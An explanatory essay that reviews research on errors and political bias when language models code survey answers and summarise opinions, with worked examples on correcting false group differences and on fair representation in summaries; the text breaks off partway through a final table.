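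Graders in these tests reward balance in the model's own replies, which matters to people who discuss politics with a chatbot. Coding requires the model to describe someone else's text, which may be one-sided. If a resident writes "No more migrants, full stop", the right code is "opposes", and a coder who looked for the other side of the argument would get it wrong. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still miscode vague answers from one party's supporters.

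Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its chat website, which ask for even-handedness. The company has found that these instructions can make a substantial difference. A researcher who sends survey answers to the model from a script would have to write their own.

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model first had to identify the stance and then state its own. Coding requires only the first step. Most models tended to oppose posts from Russia's ruling party, which they could hardly have done consistently without recognizing the positions in them.

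Debevc and colleagues came closer to a direct test by changing the politics that a model expressed and checking whether its labels changed too. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.7 with no assigned role, −7.4 when told to answer as a Marxist, and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. Political roles had only a modest effect when models looked for hate speech, accounting for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model assigned to "hate speech".

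The roles reduced accuracy more in a small test of 30 debate topics, where the models had to judge whether each topic's wording was positive or negative about its target. Left-wing roles lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, right-wing roles by about 11, and a centrist role by less than 3. An expressed leaning can therefore affect how a model labels text, but a large change in opinions didn't produce a comparably large change in hate-speech labels. A role assigned by a researcher may also affect labels differently from a leaning acquired in training.

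### Errors that change direction with the topic

If a left lean made models misread right-leaning text, their errors should point the same way on every topic. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, found no such pattern. They asked four models to label news articles on five topics as left, centre or right. In the table, a positive number means more errors towards the right, a negative number means more errors towards the left, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant imbalance:

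| | Qwen | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.23* | 0.20* | 0.15* | 0.48* |
| Race and racism | −0.52* | −0.49* | −0.61* | −0.09 |
| Immigration | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.12* | 0.23* |
| LGBT | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.21* | 0.27* |
| Abortion | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.12 | 0.20 |

The measure's exact numbers are hard to trust because it counts a right-wing article labelled "centre" as a leftward error but doesn't count a left-wing article labelled "centre" as a rightward one. If a model labelled 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing articles as "centre" and made no other mistakes, it would have treated both sides alike, but the measure would record 20 leftward errors and no rightward ones. This probably affects Gemini most, because it was the most prone to label articles from both sides as "centre". The mix of left, centre and right articles in each topic also affects the result.

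The detailed results on immigration, the council's subject, are more relevant. All four models did better on left-wing articles about immigration than on those about any other topic. But immigration was also one of the topics on which they most often labelled right-wing articles as left-wing. This is some evidence that models misread right-leaning text about immigration, though news articles are much longer and more polished than residents' answers.

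A model's skill at recognizing an article's political leaning doesn't show which side the model agrees with. Zhang and colleagues infer that Gemini is closer to the right because it recognizes right-wing articles well, but they also infer that the models have a conservative view of immigration because the models fail to recognize such articles. Both inferences treat reading skill as evidence of political opinion, but they make opposite assumptions about how the two are related.

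A small model can do much worse. *Ideology as a Problem* (Xia, Tang and Li, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 7B labelled tweets "Left" almost regardless of their benchmark label. One tweet it labelled "Left" began "Stronger border control is the only way to restore order". Yet left, centre and right tweets formed a rough order in the model's internal activity, so the model had picked up differences that its labels didn't show. A small correction to the output probabilities, trained on a fifth of the labelled tweets, raised accuracy from 45% to 66%.

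This pattern could come from a strong political bias or from the order of the options. If "Left" always came first in the list, a model that tends to pick the first option would produce the same pattern. Shuffling the options, as von der Heyde and colleagues did with their categories, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Tone as a shortcut to ideology

Models may also misread text because they rely too much on tone. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, examined 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the same articles, and Llama also scored how positive each article was about each of its topics. Chatterjee then estimated how much a more positive tone about one topic shifted the ideology label, holding constant which topics the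 article covered.

With left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, moving from a fairly negative tone about Donald Trump to a fairly positive one shifted the label to the right by:

- 0.14 for the experts
- 0.26 for GPT-4o mini
- 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B
- 0.16 for GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning on the task

Across the clearly partisan topics, the untuned models linked tone to ideology roughly two to three times as strongly as the experts did. The Trump comparison is uncertain because the experts' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.27. Llama's estimate may also be too high because Llama produced both the tone scores and the labels. This overlap doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's result as easily.

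The shortcut often works, because articles that praise Republicans tend to be right-leaning. It fails when a writer's tone toward a party doesn't match their position on the issue. Suppose a resident writes "I can't stand Reform, but they're right about immigration" (Reform UK is a right-wing party). A coder who relied on the hostile tone would choose "supports", although the resident agrees with the party's position.

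Such errors affect people who don't fit their side's usual pattern. If a model puts their answers in the category expected of their side, each side looks more uniform than it is, and the public looks more polarized.

### Strong positions coded as neutral

Other errors have the opposite effect. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gave three models 280 tweets about abortion, of which the benchmark codes put 67.5% against, 16.4% in favour and 16.1% in neither group. All three models found far less opposition and coded too many tweets as having no stance, a pattern that Kotte calls neutrality bias. Kotte tried four prompts, with these results for the share of tweets coded as "against":

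| Prompt | Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Emphasis on safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| "Deterministic text-classification function" | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Brief reasoning before the label | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

No prompt fixed the problem. Asking for brief reasoning helped Mistral most but made Qwen worse, and even the best result was 13.6 percentage points too low. Changing the prompt alone moved Mistral's estimate by 16.8 points, so two teams using the same model and tweets could have published quite different figures.

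Softening of this kind can make a divided public look moderate without favouring either side. Suppose the council surveys 500 supporters of party L and 500 of party R, and its model codes 40% of all clear positions as "mixed", whichever side they are on:

| | Party L: true | Party L: coded | Party R: true | Party R: coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports immigration | 350 | 210 | 50 | 30 |
| Mixed | 100 | 260 | 100 | 260 |
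| Opposes immigration | 50 | 30 | 350 | 210 |

The model makes 160 errors on each party's supporters, and total support still equals total opposition, so a check for political favouritism would find nothing wrong. But the share of answers coded "mixed" has grown from 20% to 52%, so the council's summary could open with "Most residents hold mixed views on immigration." The gap in opposition between the parties' supporters has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 36.

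Softening both sides equally can also hide a majority. If a model softened 40% of the clear positions on each side in Kotte's tweets, measured opposition would fall from 67.5% to 40.5%.

We can't tell from the published estimates whether Kotte's models softened one side more than the other, because the estimates cover opposition to abortion but not support for it. Some of the shortfall of 24 to 40 points may come from the benchmark codes, if human coders read a stance into tweets that only hinted at one, but it would take a great many such tweets to explain all of it.

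The bigger limitation is that the study tested only three small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on one topic from one platform. Kotte warns that the error rates may not apply to larger models, which could show the bias more weakly or more strongly. The news study provides only weak evidence on this question. Gemini tended to label both left-wing and right-wing articles as "centre", which resembles neutrality bias, but Qwen and DeepSeek more often confused left with right. A council that plans to use a current model should therefore check how often it codes clear positions as "mixed", rather than assume the problem has persisted or gone away.

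### Which errors change a published result

Large errors can leave a total unchanged if they cancel out. In another of Kotte's tests, Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of tweets were hateful, which matched the benchmark, but it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Mistral estimated 75.2% for the same tweets because it flagged 60.4% of the non-hateful ones. If the council used a model like Mistral to remove abusive answers before coding, it could lose many legitimate complaints.

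Small error rates can create a finding. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, recoded 2,459 YouTube comments from an earlier study that compared discussion under satirical videos with discussion under other news videos. They used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B and two Llama models with several prompts. Most combinations of model and prompt matched the human codes on whether a comment was rational 84% or 85% of the time.

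Human coders found no significant difference in the share of rational comments between satire and other news. Every combination of model and prompt coded more comments as rational under satire, and for most combinations, the relationship differed significantly from the one in the human codes. The models also shared many of their errors, so checking one model against another could have made the false difference look more credible.

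Models with no political leaning could produce this result if their errors were related to the comparison the researchers cared about. Choosing the model with the best F1 score wouldn't have solved the problem, because for rational comments, combinations with higher F1 scores tended to be further from the human result. Stolwijk and colleagues report a similar pattern for whether a comment was conservative.

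## How coding errors become false findings, and how to correct them

Even fairly accurate codes can create a false difference between groups, like the one between satire and other news, if the errors are spread unevenly across those groups.

### From error rates to a false gap

When a model counts the answers in a category, it counts the ones that belong there and that it recognizes, plus the ones that it puts there by mistake. If p is the true prevalence, the share it reports will on average be:

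reported share = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a survey has 5,000 supporters of party L and 5,000 of party R, and 40% of each group oppose a policy. The model's specificity is 0.95 for both parties, but its recall is 0.90 for party L and 0.70 for party R, perhaps because party R's supporters more often write things like "the town can't cope" than "I'm against it".

| | Party L | Party R |
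|---|---|---|
| Answers that oppose the policy | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Opposed answers the model finds | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Other answers it wrongly adds | 150 | 150 |
| Opposition it reports | 39% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 85% |

The model's coding produces a gap of 8 percentage points between two parties that don't differ at all, even though its overall accuracy is 89%, which would look respectable in a validation study. The usual margin of error covers only chance in who took part in the survey, not coding errors. For this gap it is about 2 points, so the difference looks highly significant. Collecting more answers would make the false gap look more certain, because with 50,000 supporters of each party the margin would shrink to 0.6 points while the gap stayed the same.

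*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the automatic codes were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, rather than the expected 95%.

Errors that occur at the same rate in both parties are less dangerous because they can hide a real gap between the parties but can't create a false one. They multiply the true gap by (recall + specificity − 1). If recall were 0.80 and specificity 0.95 for everyone, this factor would be 0.75, so a true gap of 40 points would appear as 30, and a gap of zero would stay at zero.

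### Errors that cancel in the total

Comparing the model's total with a hand count may not reveal errors that differ by party. Suppose parties L and R are the same size, and true opposition is 40% in each. If the model has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 for party L, and a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for party R, it will report 45% opposition in party L and 35% in party R. The total of 40% is correct, but the 10-point gap between the parties is false.

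Errors can also cancel within a single group, but only at one prevalence. Zephyr's errors in Kotte's hate-speech test balanced only because 43% of the tweets were hateful. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label 28% of tweets hateful in a group where 10% were, and 55% in a group where 70% were. The measured gap between the groups would be 27 percentage points instead of the true 60.

Coding errors don't always distort comparisons between groups. Hudde and Taflinger's estimates hardly changed when they used the models' codes instead of their own. But researchers can't tell whether the same is true of their data without hand-coding some responses from each group.

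### Working backwards from the error rates

If the council knows the model's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true prevalence:

p = (reported share − (1 − specificity)) / (recall + specificity − 1)

- **Party L:** (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.85 = 40%
- **Party R:** (0.31 − 0.05) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.65 = 40%

The correction removes the false gap only because it uses each party's own error rates. If the council used the average recall of 0.80 for both parties, it would get 45% and 35%, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to almost 11.

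The error rates have to be estimated from hand-coded answers, and often very few of those can be used to estimate recall. Among 100 hand-coded answers from party R, about 40 would be opposed, which gives the recall estimate a margin of error of about 14 points. For rare views, the formula can produce a negative corrected share, as it does when a model finds a view in 4% of answers and the council believes the model's specificity is 0.95.

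### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more robust method that doesn't require recall or specificity. For party R, the council would proceed as follows:

1. The model codes all 5,000 answers and reports 31% opposition.
2. Staff draw 100 of these answers at random and code them by hand.
3. They compare the two sets of codes. In a typical sample, the model misses 12 opposed answers and wrongly adds 3, so its count is 9 too low.
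4. They subtract this average error of −9 points from the model's figure, which gives 40%.

In a typical sample from party L, the model misses 4 answers and adds 3, so the corrected figure is 39% plus 1 point, again 40%. If 1 stands for "opposed" and 0 for any other code, the general formula is:

corrected share = model's share of all answers − average of (model code − hand code) in the sample

The council again has to correct each party's figure separately. If it pooled the 200 hand-coded answers and added the same 5 points to both figures, it would report 44% and 36%, and the false gap would not shrink.

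Real samples won't contain exactly nine net misses, so the corrected figure has a margin of error of its own. For one party, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the model's codes / N)

Here n is the number of hand-coded answers and N is the total number of answers. For the gap between two parties, the council adds the two parties' variances before taking the square root. With 100 hand-coded answers per party, the sum is (0.070 + 0.142) / 100 + (0.238 + 0.214) / 5,000, or about 0.0022, and the margin is 9 points.

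| Hand-coded answers per party | Margin on the gap, hand codes alone | Margin on the gap, corrected model codes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 9 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 5 points |

The uncorrected gap was 8 points, give or take 2. With 100 hand codes per party, the corrected gap is about zero, give or take 9. The much wider margin accurately reflects how little the council knows. Even with 400 hand codes per party, the council couldn't confirm a true gap of 4 points.

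Egami and colleagues developed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, which suits analyses that relate a code to several characteristics at once, such as party, age and region. Every answer gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (hand code − prediction)

R is 1 if staff hand-coded the answer and 0 otherwise, and π is the answer's chance of entering the hand-coded sample. The prediction comes from a separate statistical model, trained on the hand-coded answers to predict the hand code from the language model's code and the respondent's characteristics. Researchers split the data into several parts and predict each part using hand codes only from the others, so that no answer's own hand code influences its prediction.

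If staff hand-code 100 of 5,000 answers, π is 0.02 and each sampled answer stands for 50. Suppose the prediction is the language model's code. The nine net misses from party R then count as 450 answers, which is 9% of 5,000, the same correction as before. Individual values look strange, since a missed opposed answer gets a value of 50 and a wrongly added one gets −49, but their averages are right, and researchers can use the values in a regression in place of the codes.

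Both methods correct totals and comparisons but not individual answers, so most of the 600 opposed answers that the model missed in party R would still be absent from any list of objections that officials read.

Free software exists for both methods. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) comes with tutorials for the packages ppi_py and dsl.

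### What the corrections assume

The hand-coded answers need to be a random sample, and the researchers need to know each answer's chance of selection. If staff code the first 100 answers to arrive, or the ones that look odd, the average error in their sample may be quite different from the average error overall. Design-based supervised learning allows unequal chances, as long as none is zero. For example, the council could give answers from a small party a 10% chance and all others a 2% chance. It couldn't reuse the hand codes from last year's survey, because the model may make different errors on this year's answers.

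Both methods also treat the hand codes as correct, so they estimate the result the hand coders would have reached if they had coded every answer. If the coders put too many of party R's vague answers under "opposes", the corrected figure will overstate party R's opposition.

Human coding errors, like model errors, can cancel out in a total and still distort a comparison. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated this problem with 50,000 texts and two imperfect coders who read a tenth of them. Both coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts, so combining their votes didn't remove the errors they shared. When Chew and Williams used the combined votes for the correction, the estimate of overall prevalence was off by less than one percentage point on average. But the estimated relationship between the code and a characteristic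 of the texts was at least 41% too weak, and none of its confidence intervals contained the true value.

Chew and Williams propose that an expert decide the correct codes for a random part of the hand-coded sample. The expert's decisions correct the hand codes, which then correct the model's. The expert can focus on answers the coders disagreed about but must also review some they agreed on, to catch mistakes the coders share. In tests on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the benchmark value for the relationship between being logged in and making personal attacks was −1.42. A standard correction based on two coders' votes was off by 0.33, and the new method was off by 0.01. The benchmark came from another panel of online workers, so the test measures how well the method recovers that panel's view.

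Chew and Williams find that when the expert is biased, their method reproduces that bias. A council that relies on one expert for a divided issue therefore still faces the question of whose reading counts. The ambiguity-aware bounds that Nakamura and colleagues propose are a better fit for answers with no single right code, because they don't require one.

### How often the choice of model decides the conclusion

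Researchers who skip these corrections are assuming that their model's errors don't affect the comparison they care about. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this assumption would be wrong. The title is a play on "p-hacking", trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

The team collected 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies. The texts included British party manifestos and answers to the British Election Study's question about the most important issue. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, coded them with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million codes.

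Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses, all about whether the share of texts with a certain code differs between two groups. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half of the groupings came from information in the original datasets, such as the author's gender, and the rest from whether a text contained a certain keyword. For each hypothesis, the team checked whether the model's codes led to the same conclusion as the human codes:

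| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a significant difference where the human codes had none | 26% | 26% |
| Found no significant difference where the human codes had one | 32% | 59% |
| Found a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three rows because the top row covers hypotheses without a real difference and the next two cover hypotheses with a real difference. GPT-4o missed far fewer real differences than the smallest model but found false ones just as often. Even when it correctly detected a difference, its estimate of the difference's size was off by 41% on average.

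The risk of a wrong conclusion was among the highest for some political coding tasks. It exceeded 65% for some models when they coded ideology or how texts frame an issue, compared with as little as 5% for detecting humour. High agreement among human coders did not predict a low risk, and neither a high F1 score nor passing the alternative annotator test guaranteed correct conclusions.

The team also looked at how much a dishonest researcher could achieve by choosing among the models and prompts:

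- For 94% of the hypotheses without a difference in the human codes, at least one combination found a significant difference. For 99%, at least one correctly found none.
- For 98% of the hypotheses with a difference, at least one combination hid it. For 68%, at least one reversed it.

For more than nine in ten hypotheses, the choice of model and prompt could decide the conclusion. Anyone who tries about a hundred combinations can expect a few false positives by chance alone, but the problem remained when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models. Researchers could still find a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and hide a real one for 68% of the others. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and report every combination they tried.

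The 31% figure needs some caution. A significance test reduces a continuous result to a yes or no, so a few changed codes can reverse a borderline conclusion. For results close to the threshold, the rate of false differences rose to nearly 70%. A second team of human coders would probably have reversed some conclusions too. But the risk was still considerable well away from the threshold, and the researchers had removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than coding divided opinion. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better, although increasing Qwen2.5's size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters lowered the risk only from 35% to 32%.

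*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeats a 2019 analysis by Rozenas and Stukal, who argued that state-controlled media credit their country's politicians for good economic news and blame outside forces for bad news. The measure was how much more often Russian officials appeared as the cause of good news than of bad news. The data led to opposing conclusions depending on which model coded the news.

### When correction is worth its cost

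Anyone with enough hand codes to correct a model could instead publish the result from the hand codes alone. The model's codes are worth adding only if they make the margin of error noticeably smaller.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive a rule of thumb for the saving in hand coding in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. When the model has coded far more answers than people have, using its codes reduces the number of hand codes needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's codes and the hand codes. An R² of 0.5 therefore halves the number needed. In the example of the two parties, R² is 0.73 for party L and 0.47 for party R, so the model saves less hand coding for party R, whose answers it codes less accurately.

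In practice, using a model sometimes saves little hand coding. In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, a model classified 500 texts as misinformation or not with 78% accuracy, and its estimate of the share of misinformation was typically wrong by 9.2 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 hand-coded texts reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, but using those 100 hand codes alone would have given a typical error of 5.0 points.

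Researchers disagree about whether correction usually gives better estimates than hand codes alone. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two correction methods on four datasets, using codes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models. On average, both methods came closer than hand codes alone to the result from a fully hand-coded dataset. Design-based supervised learning did better than prediction-powered inference overall, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than hand codes alone, for reasons the team could not identify. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 hand codes, though these analyses estimated five quantities at once, which takes more data than estimating a simple share.

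Baumann and colleagues reported less favourable results. In their tests, using 1,000 hand codes alone led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used model codes. The corrections greatly reduced false differences, but they missed real differences more often than uncorrected codes did, by up to 60 percentage points.

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from the target, while Baumann and colleagues counted how often it fell on the wrong side of a significance threshold. Many of the datasets in the Baumann study were also small. If people have already coded 1,000 of 2,000 texts, a model's codes for the rest can't add much information. The case for correction is therefore strongest when there are many thousands of answers and only a few hundred have been coded by hand. Neither study's results support publishing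 a comparison between groups based on uncorrected model codes alone.

This correction helps least with minority views. Suppose that 5% of 5,000 people hold a view, and that the model finds it with a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. 400 hand codes alone estimate the view's share with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Subtracting the model's average error from its estimate gives a wider margin of 2.5 points, so the council would do better to use only the hand codes. The margin is wider because the model's many false positives add more noise than its correct codes remove.

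*PPI++* (2023) introduced a version of prediction-powered inference that avoids most of this loss. It gives the model's codes a weight that depends on how closely they follow the hand codes, and ignores them if that weight is zero. In this example, the margin would fall to 1.9 points, only slightly better than with hand codes alone. According to the paper, the method's confidence intervals "always improve" on those from hand codes alone.

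In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that this promise holds only for large samples. The method has to estimate the weight from the same few hand codes, and a poor estimate can add more error than the model's codes remove. For the method to help with data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between model codes and hand codes has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 hand codes and 0.24 for 20. Yes/no codes don't follow a bell curve, so these values are only a rough guide, but most usable models should exceed them for common codes. The risk is greater for a rare view, because 20 hand-coded answers might include only one person who holds it.

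When a view is rare, it is also hard to find the answers that the model missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) points out that wrong additions are easy to measure because they are all in the small group of answers that the model flagged, whereas misses are scattered among the rest. In the example, the model flags about 410 answers, more than half of them wrongly, and staff would notice this almost immediately. The 75 answers it missed are among the other 4,590 or so, and staff who read 100 of those at random would probably find only one or two.

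*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that researchers can get more precise corrected estimates from the same hand codes by saving and using the model's probabilities for every code, not just its top choice. The probabilities could also guide the sampling. An answer with a 30% chance of expressing the rare view, according to the model, is a better place to look for a miss than one with a 1% chance, and design-based supervised learning allows staff to sample such answers more heavily. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, however, choosing answers by the model's stated confidence made only a minor difference.

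## Which opinions summaries leave out

Corrections like these need a code for every answer, which a written summary doesn't provide. An official can check whether each sentence in the summary is true of at least one resident, but can't tell from the summary alone whose opinions it left out.

Suppose 100 residents write to the council about a plan to house asylum seekers in an old barracks outside the town. Seventy support the plan. Twenty oppose it because the town's only doctor's surgery is already full. The other ten oppose it because the barracks are miles from the nearest shop or bus stop, which would be hard on the asylum seekers. An accurate summary needs only one sentence, such as "Seventy residents support the plan, 20 oppose it because the surgery is full, and 10 oppose it because the barracks are too isolated for the people who would live there."

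### From 100 answers to a paragraph

Summarizing these answers requires selecting points, merging similar ones, rewording them and indicating how common they are with words such as "most" or "some". A language model often does all of this in one pass, without recording its choices.

A poor summary might read "Most residents support the plan, but some worry about the surgery." This is accurate but leaves out ten people. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) call this inclusion bias when it keeps happening to the same group. They distinguish it from hallucination bias, where summaries misstate what members of a group said. They had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. Two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B, favoured late speakers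 and left out many of those in the middle altogether. Speaking order mattered least for GPT-5. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the effect of speaking order.

A summary that merges opinions can count them correctly but misstate the reasons behind them. If it reads "Thirty residents oppose the plan because of its impact on the town", ten people who objected out of concern for the asylum seekers now appear to be complaining about them. Merging can also obscure direct disagreement. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes "opinion smoothing", in which a summary suggests a consensus that doesn't exist. In the film reviews used in the paper, critics directly contradicted each other on something such as the plot or the acting for about 40% of the films. If half the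 critics find a film's pacing gripping and half find it dull, a summary that calls the pacing average reports an opinion none of them holds. GPT-5 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model handled such conflicts reasonably well when they read all the reviews at once, but other models did much worse.

Models differ greatly in which opinions they select and merge. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium labelled each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument in a word or two. Their support and opposition labels matched the human ones 93% to 96% of the time on average. But all four models named the same main argument for only 1.4% of the comments, and for 78% they named three or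 four different arguments between them.

Part of the disagreement is just wording. For one comment by a shop worker, GPT-5.4 wrote "small store burden" and Llama wrote "Small Business Impact", which a reader might well treat as the same point. The researchers grouped similar labels automatically before comparing them, but such grouping is imperfect. When they gave the models a fixed list of 17 arguments written by experts, full agreement rose to 30%. Even then, Gemini chose the same argument as a human coder 70% of the time and Mistral only 41%. A council that tested its summarizing tool only on support and opposition would see a score above 90% but wouldn't learn whether the summaries kept people's reasons.

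Rewording can also change an opinion. Suppose a resident writes "I'd support this if they opened a second surgery first", and the summary reads "Residents would welcome more investment in healthcare." The summary omits both the condition and any sign of what the resident thinks about the barracks. This resembles the neutrality bias that some models show when they code tweets, but here nobody can count how many answers it affected. The change may also be slight. In the study by Najera and colleagues, a trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin wrote that food insecurity was growing. Most of the models' labels were about access to food, but the human reader labelled the comment "food insecurity" because that covers more than access.

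Vague words for quantity, such as "some" and "many", are hard to prove wrong. "Some residents oppose the plan" is true whether 3, 30 or 45 out of 100 oppose it. "Many residents are worried about the surgery" could describe 20 people or 60. A summary with several such phrases can make a small group look like half the town, even if every sentence is true.

### What would a fair summary look like?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define two standards for a fair summary in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*. Under proportional representation, which they call ratio fairness, each group's share of the summary matches its share of the input. Under equal representation, every group gets the same share regardless of its size. For the plan to use the barracks, a proportional summary would give the three views 70%, 20% and 10% of the space, and an equal one would give each a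 third.

Proportional representation suits a summary that tells readers how opinion divides. It is less suitable when officials are looking for problems they have overlooked, because one resident who knows that the barracks flood every winter may be more useful than 70 who like the plan. Equal representation ensures that officials hear about the flooding, but each side's share of the summary depends on how someone divides the views. If the council counts two views, for and against, each gets half of the summary, but if it counts the two reasons for opposition separately, opposition gets two thirds.

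Zhang and colleagues measure each group's "share of the input" by counting words rather than people. If the 70 supporters write 10 words each, the 20 people worried about the surgery write 30 each, and the 10 worried about isolation write 70 each, the groups' shares are 35%, 30% and 35%. By that measure, a summary that gave 70% of its space to the supporters would be badly skewed towards them.

Suppose the council counts people, wants a proportional summary, and has room for five sentences with one view in each. An exact match is impossible, since each sentence is 20% of the summary. One common way to measure how far a summary is from the input is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

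distance = ½ × Σ |share of input − share of summary|

| | Support | Against: surgery | Against: isolation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Summary with 4, 1 and 0 sentences | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Summary with 3, 1 and 1 sentences | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.10 |

For both summaries, the differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so the distance is half of 0.20, or 0.10. No other split of five sentences comes closer. But the first summary leaves out the ten residents who mentioned isolation, so its readers won't know that anyone raised it. The second includes all three views and only reduces the supporters' share, the largest, by a seventh. The distance is the same because it adds up the lost space regardless of which group lost it.

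Zhang and colleagues use a different rule, which does distinguish these summaries. They call a group under-represented if its share of the summary is less than 80% of its share of the input. The residents worried about isolation would need at least 8% of the first summary and get nothing, so it fails. The supporters would need at least 56% of the second and get 60%, so it passes. Zhang and colleagues also report the average shortfall across groups, but that is 3.3 points for both summaries, so like the distance, it doesn't distinguish them.

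One study applied the 80% rule to nine models from 2023 and earlier. On sets of tweets about the 2016 US election, GPT-4's summaries under-represented at least one political group about 80% of the time, and the best model's summaries did so 79% of the time. These rates are less alarming than they look because the rule is very strict for short texts. If three groups are equally large and each sentence belongs to one group, a five-sentence summary always fails. At least one group gets no more than one sentence, or 20% of the summary, when it needs 27% (80% of its one-third share).

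The team also checked 100 human-written summaries of product and business reviews. By most of its measures, these were unfair more often than GPT-3.5's summaries of the same reviews. By one measure, 68% of the human summaries of business reviews were unfair, compared with 21% of the model's. By another, the model did slightly worse, with 64% of its summaries unfair compared with 56% of the human ones. The human writers presumably weren't trying to match the proportions, so these results are weak evidence of how well a careful official would do.

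All of these measures are based on how much space a summary gives each view. A summary can spend a full sentence on a view and say there that only 10% of residents hold it, but stating that figure would not improve its score on any of the measures.

### People with uncommon views

The largest test on opinions in people's own words is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduced the DeliberationBank dataset. The team collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as refugees, health insurance and tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of parts of this material.

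Next, the team recruited another 4,500 people. Each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective (representativeness), how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The team trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of these evaluations. It predicts a person's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the question, that person's opinion and the summary.

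This judge let the team score far more summaries than people could read. The team tested 18 models, whose average scores over the four criteria ranged from 0.55 for Qwen3 0.6B to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, but levelled off at about 100. Unlike in the parliamentary debates, an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect for the two models the team checked. The team prompted the models to give any statistics as percentages, but none of the four criteria covers whether the percentages were right.

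To study minority views, the team collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and how AI had changed people's lives. It identified these views in two ways. First, it asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Second, it used a program that converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar answers lay close together, and flagged the roughly 10% of answers that were most isolated compared with their neighbours. On tariffs, the program compared answers only among people with the same stance, so it picked out unusual reasons rather than unusual positions. On AI, it compared answers on the same theme.

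The table shows how much lower the representativeness scores were for each group than for everyone else:

| | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
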